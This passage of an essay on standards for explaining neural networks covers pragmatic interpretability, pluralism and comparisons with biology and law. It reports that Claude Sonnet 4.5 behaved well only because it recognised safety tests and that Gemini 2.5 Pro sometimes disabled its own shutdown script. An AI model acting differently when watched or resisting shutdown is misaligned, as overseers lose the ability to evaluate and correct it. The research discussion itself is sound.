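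Nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models, so the method that does best on this list can't be used on the models people most want to explain. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, point out that computer science demands less than philosophy in that an approach can be useful without defining explanation exactly, but more in that a computer has to be able to carry it out. A ranking by virtues alone doesn't account for whether a computer can carry out each method.

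The list is probably most useful for finding what a method neglects. Researchers using sparse autoencoders traditionally measured simplicity by counting active features, which is crude. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring the length of the whole description instead gave researchers a principled way to choose the number of features and avoided unwanted feature splitting.

### Interpretability as a means

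Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a problem here to solve. As Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises it, her argument is roughly this:

1. People want interpretable systems for the sake of other things, such as fairness and reliability.
2. "Interpretable" has no clear meaning. It could refer to the prediction, to the inner workings or to the justification.
3. There may be other ways to get fairness and reliability.
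4. So developers should pursue those goals directly, by whatever means work.

On this view, a lender can look for bias by comparing its decisions across groups, find errors by testing the model on new cases, and earn trust through its record without defining interpretability. Grote takes a similar view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity is a problem insofar as it may keep a model from working for new patients or keep clinicians from using it well, and he considers proven reliability as one alternative to explanations.

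The third premise is only partly true, because tests find only the errors that someone thought to test for. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would have done well on any test set with snow behind every wolf, and people learned from an explanation which pictures to try next. Comparing groups also won't reveal that one applicant's file contains another customer's missed payments. The first premise is doubtful in Europe, where the applicant now has a legal right to an explanation, whatever else the lender does for her.

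The second premise is a reason to specify which meaning one intends. Krishnan does this herself when she distinguishes a causal account of an answer from a justification of it. That distinction is one contribution philosophy and law can make. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan does not claim a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

### Judging an explanation by its use

Many engineers would rather ask what an explanation lets them do. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind defended this approach in late 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and it now measures progress on proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for a goal that researchers can't test yet. It argues mainly that researchers easily fool themselves without such a result, that success on a well-chosen task is a sign of real progress,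 and that the useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding.

The team's work on sparse autoencoders supports the first premise. The team spent months improving how closely a few active features could rebuild a model's activations, but learned little about whether the technique was useful. They had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were good at revealing things nobody had expected, but Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that much simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a known concept. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the team had been improving accuracy and simplicity without gaining much fruitfulness.

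Nanda's favourite success came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers computed a direction in its activations that separated test prompts from ordinary ones and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This result was useful without any account of how the model recognises a test. But inferring from the 8% how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test requires the explanatory claim that the subtraction removed the suspicion and didn't cause the misbehaviour in some other way. One way to check this is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size.

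Another of the team's cases shows how close the two sides are. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need a theory to think of this test, but changing one thing and watching the result is what Woodward's account of explanation requires.

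*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a test made up of such cases but miss strategic deception. To judge whether a task is a good proxy, researchers have to say what success on it would show about the model, and theories of explanation can help with that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on a further task as a kind of fruitfulness. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much time to spend on understanding that has no use yet.

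### Whether the systems are too complex

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that mechanistic explanation of such complex systems is feasible. If they are right, holding interpretability to a demanding standard from biology only guarantees that it will fail. Their doubt is justified only if a large network's behaviour depends on a vast number of interactions and no description short enough for a person to follow can be faithful to them.

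The first is hard to deny. Williams and colleagues reply to the second that mechanisms exist at many levels and that a description of small parts is no more real than one of large parts. A biologist can explain how the heart pumps without mentioning molecules. Their reply answers the charge of reductionism, but it doesn't show that a large network has good short descriptions at any level. Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda himself now thinks the most ambitious version of the programme is probably dead.

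Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research accepts that explanation may never catch up with the complexity of models, but thinks this matters less than it seems because people can use models and explanations that are both partly wrong. This holds for many uses, but anyone relying on a partial explanation still needs to know what it leaves out. The complexity of networks is therefore a good reason not to demand complete explanations of their mechanisms, but it is only a weak argument against having standards for incomplete ones.

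### Networks, organisms and people in court

Biologists and lawyers developed their standards for things that differ from networks in several ways.

| | Trained network | Organism | Judge or defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact record of every internal state | Yes | No | No |
| Exact copies that one can rerun | Yes | No | No |
| Same internal parts as others of its kind | Sometimes | Mostly | Mostly |
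| Can answer for a decision | No | No | Yes |

The upper two rows make some standards easier to meet. A court that applies the but-for test has to estimate what would have happened without the defendant's act, whereas an auditor can change one entry in the applicant's file and run the model again. Tests based on interventions can therefore be applied to networks, as can the NESS test when the set of facts is small. Biologists accept gaps in a mechanism partly because they can't observe everything, but a researcher who could fill a gap with an hour of computing has less excuse for guessing.

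This has limits. Outsiders often have no access to the model. An AI agent that browses the web may find different pages the next time, so nobody can rerun its whole task exactly. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, researchers don't yet understand networks despite having perfect measurements and repeatable experiments. These make it easy to test a hypothesis, but researchers still have to think of one to test.

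A surgeon can expect the next patient's heart to have four chambers because people inherit the same body plan. Neural networks don't always share circuits in this way. Biologists study a few specimens and draw conclusions about the species, but interpretability researchers can't do the same with networks unless they have evidence that training reliably produces the structure in question.

Legal standards for giving reasons apply to the lender and not to its network, because a network can't answer for its reasons as a judge can. Findings about how people misread explanations apply unchanged to explanations of a network, because people still read them.

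### Many explanations, each with its own test

If different standards suit different questions, perhaps no single theory of explanation is right for all of interpretability. Philosophers call this view explanatory pluralism. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) distinguishes four types of explanation by what people want to do with them. The examples here apply these types to the lender.

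| Type | Aim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Expose the inner steps | "The program checked your income" | A log in which it never reads her income |
| Explication | Make an output understandable | "Either problem was enough for a refusal" | Readers who still expect approval for someone with one problem |
| Expectation | Generalise about behaviour | "It refuses everyone with missed payments" | An approval of someone with missed payments |
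| Role | Justify using the model | "Missed payments are a sign of default" | Repayment records that show no link |

One objection to pluralism is that it could excuse any method. If a researcher's feature scores fail to describe the model's steps, the researcher can say the scores were meant to answer another question. Bas van Fraassen's theory of explanation has a similar difficulty. As Naik and Turán present it, an explanation answers the question "why this rather than the alternatives?", and the context determines whether the relevant answer is, for example, a cause, a purpose or a justification. Critics object that the theory doesn't specify what can count as relevant. If anything can count, a lender could declare star signs relevant and explain refusing a loan by the applicant's birthday.

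Naik and Turán deal with this in practice by having the user specify the kind of explanation before anyone designs the tool. A chemist might ask which part of a molecule led a network to classify it as it did. The designer then has to build something that finds such parts, or show that no efficient method can. This way, the designer, whose method is being tested, doesn't choose the kind of explanation. The chemist may still ask a question that isn't sensible, but at least she gets an answer to the question she asked.

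Pluralists can add that an explanation must still answer its own question correctly, and that the correct answer doesn't depend on the person even when the choice of question does. Yao treats truth and understanding as separate criteria, so an explanation that people find helpful can still fail because it is false. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) similarly holds that the quality of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and abilities, but that the explanation's steps should also match the model's.

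Pluralism also doesn't allow contradictions. An anatomist and a cell biologist can divide the heart into different parts without disagreeing about what happens when a valve fails. The two research groups in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, so at least one was wrong about something. An experiment for which the groups predict different results could show which. Researchers who state their question and its test before they see the results can't rescue a failed explanation by changing the question afterwards.
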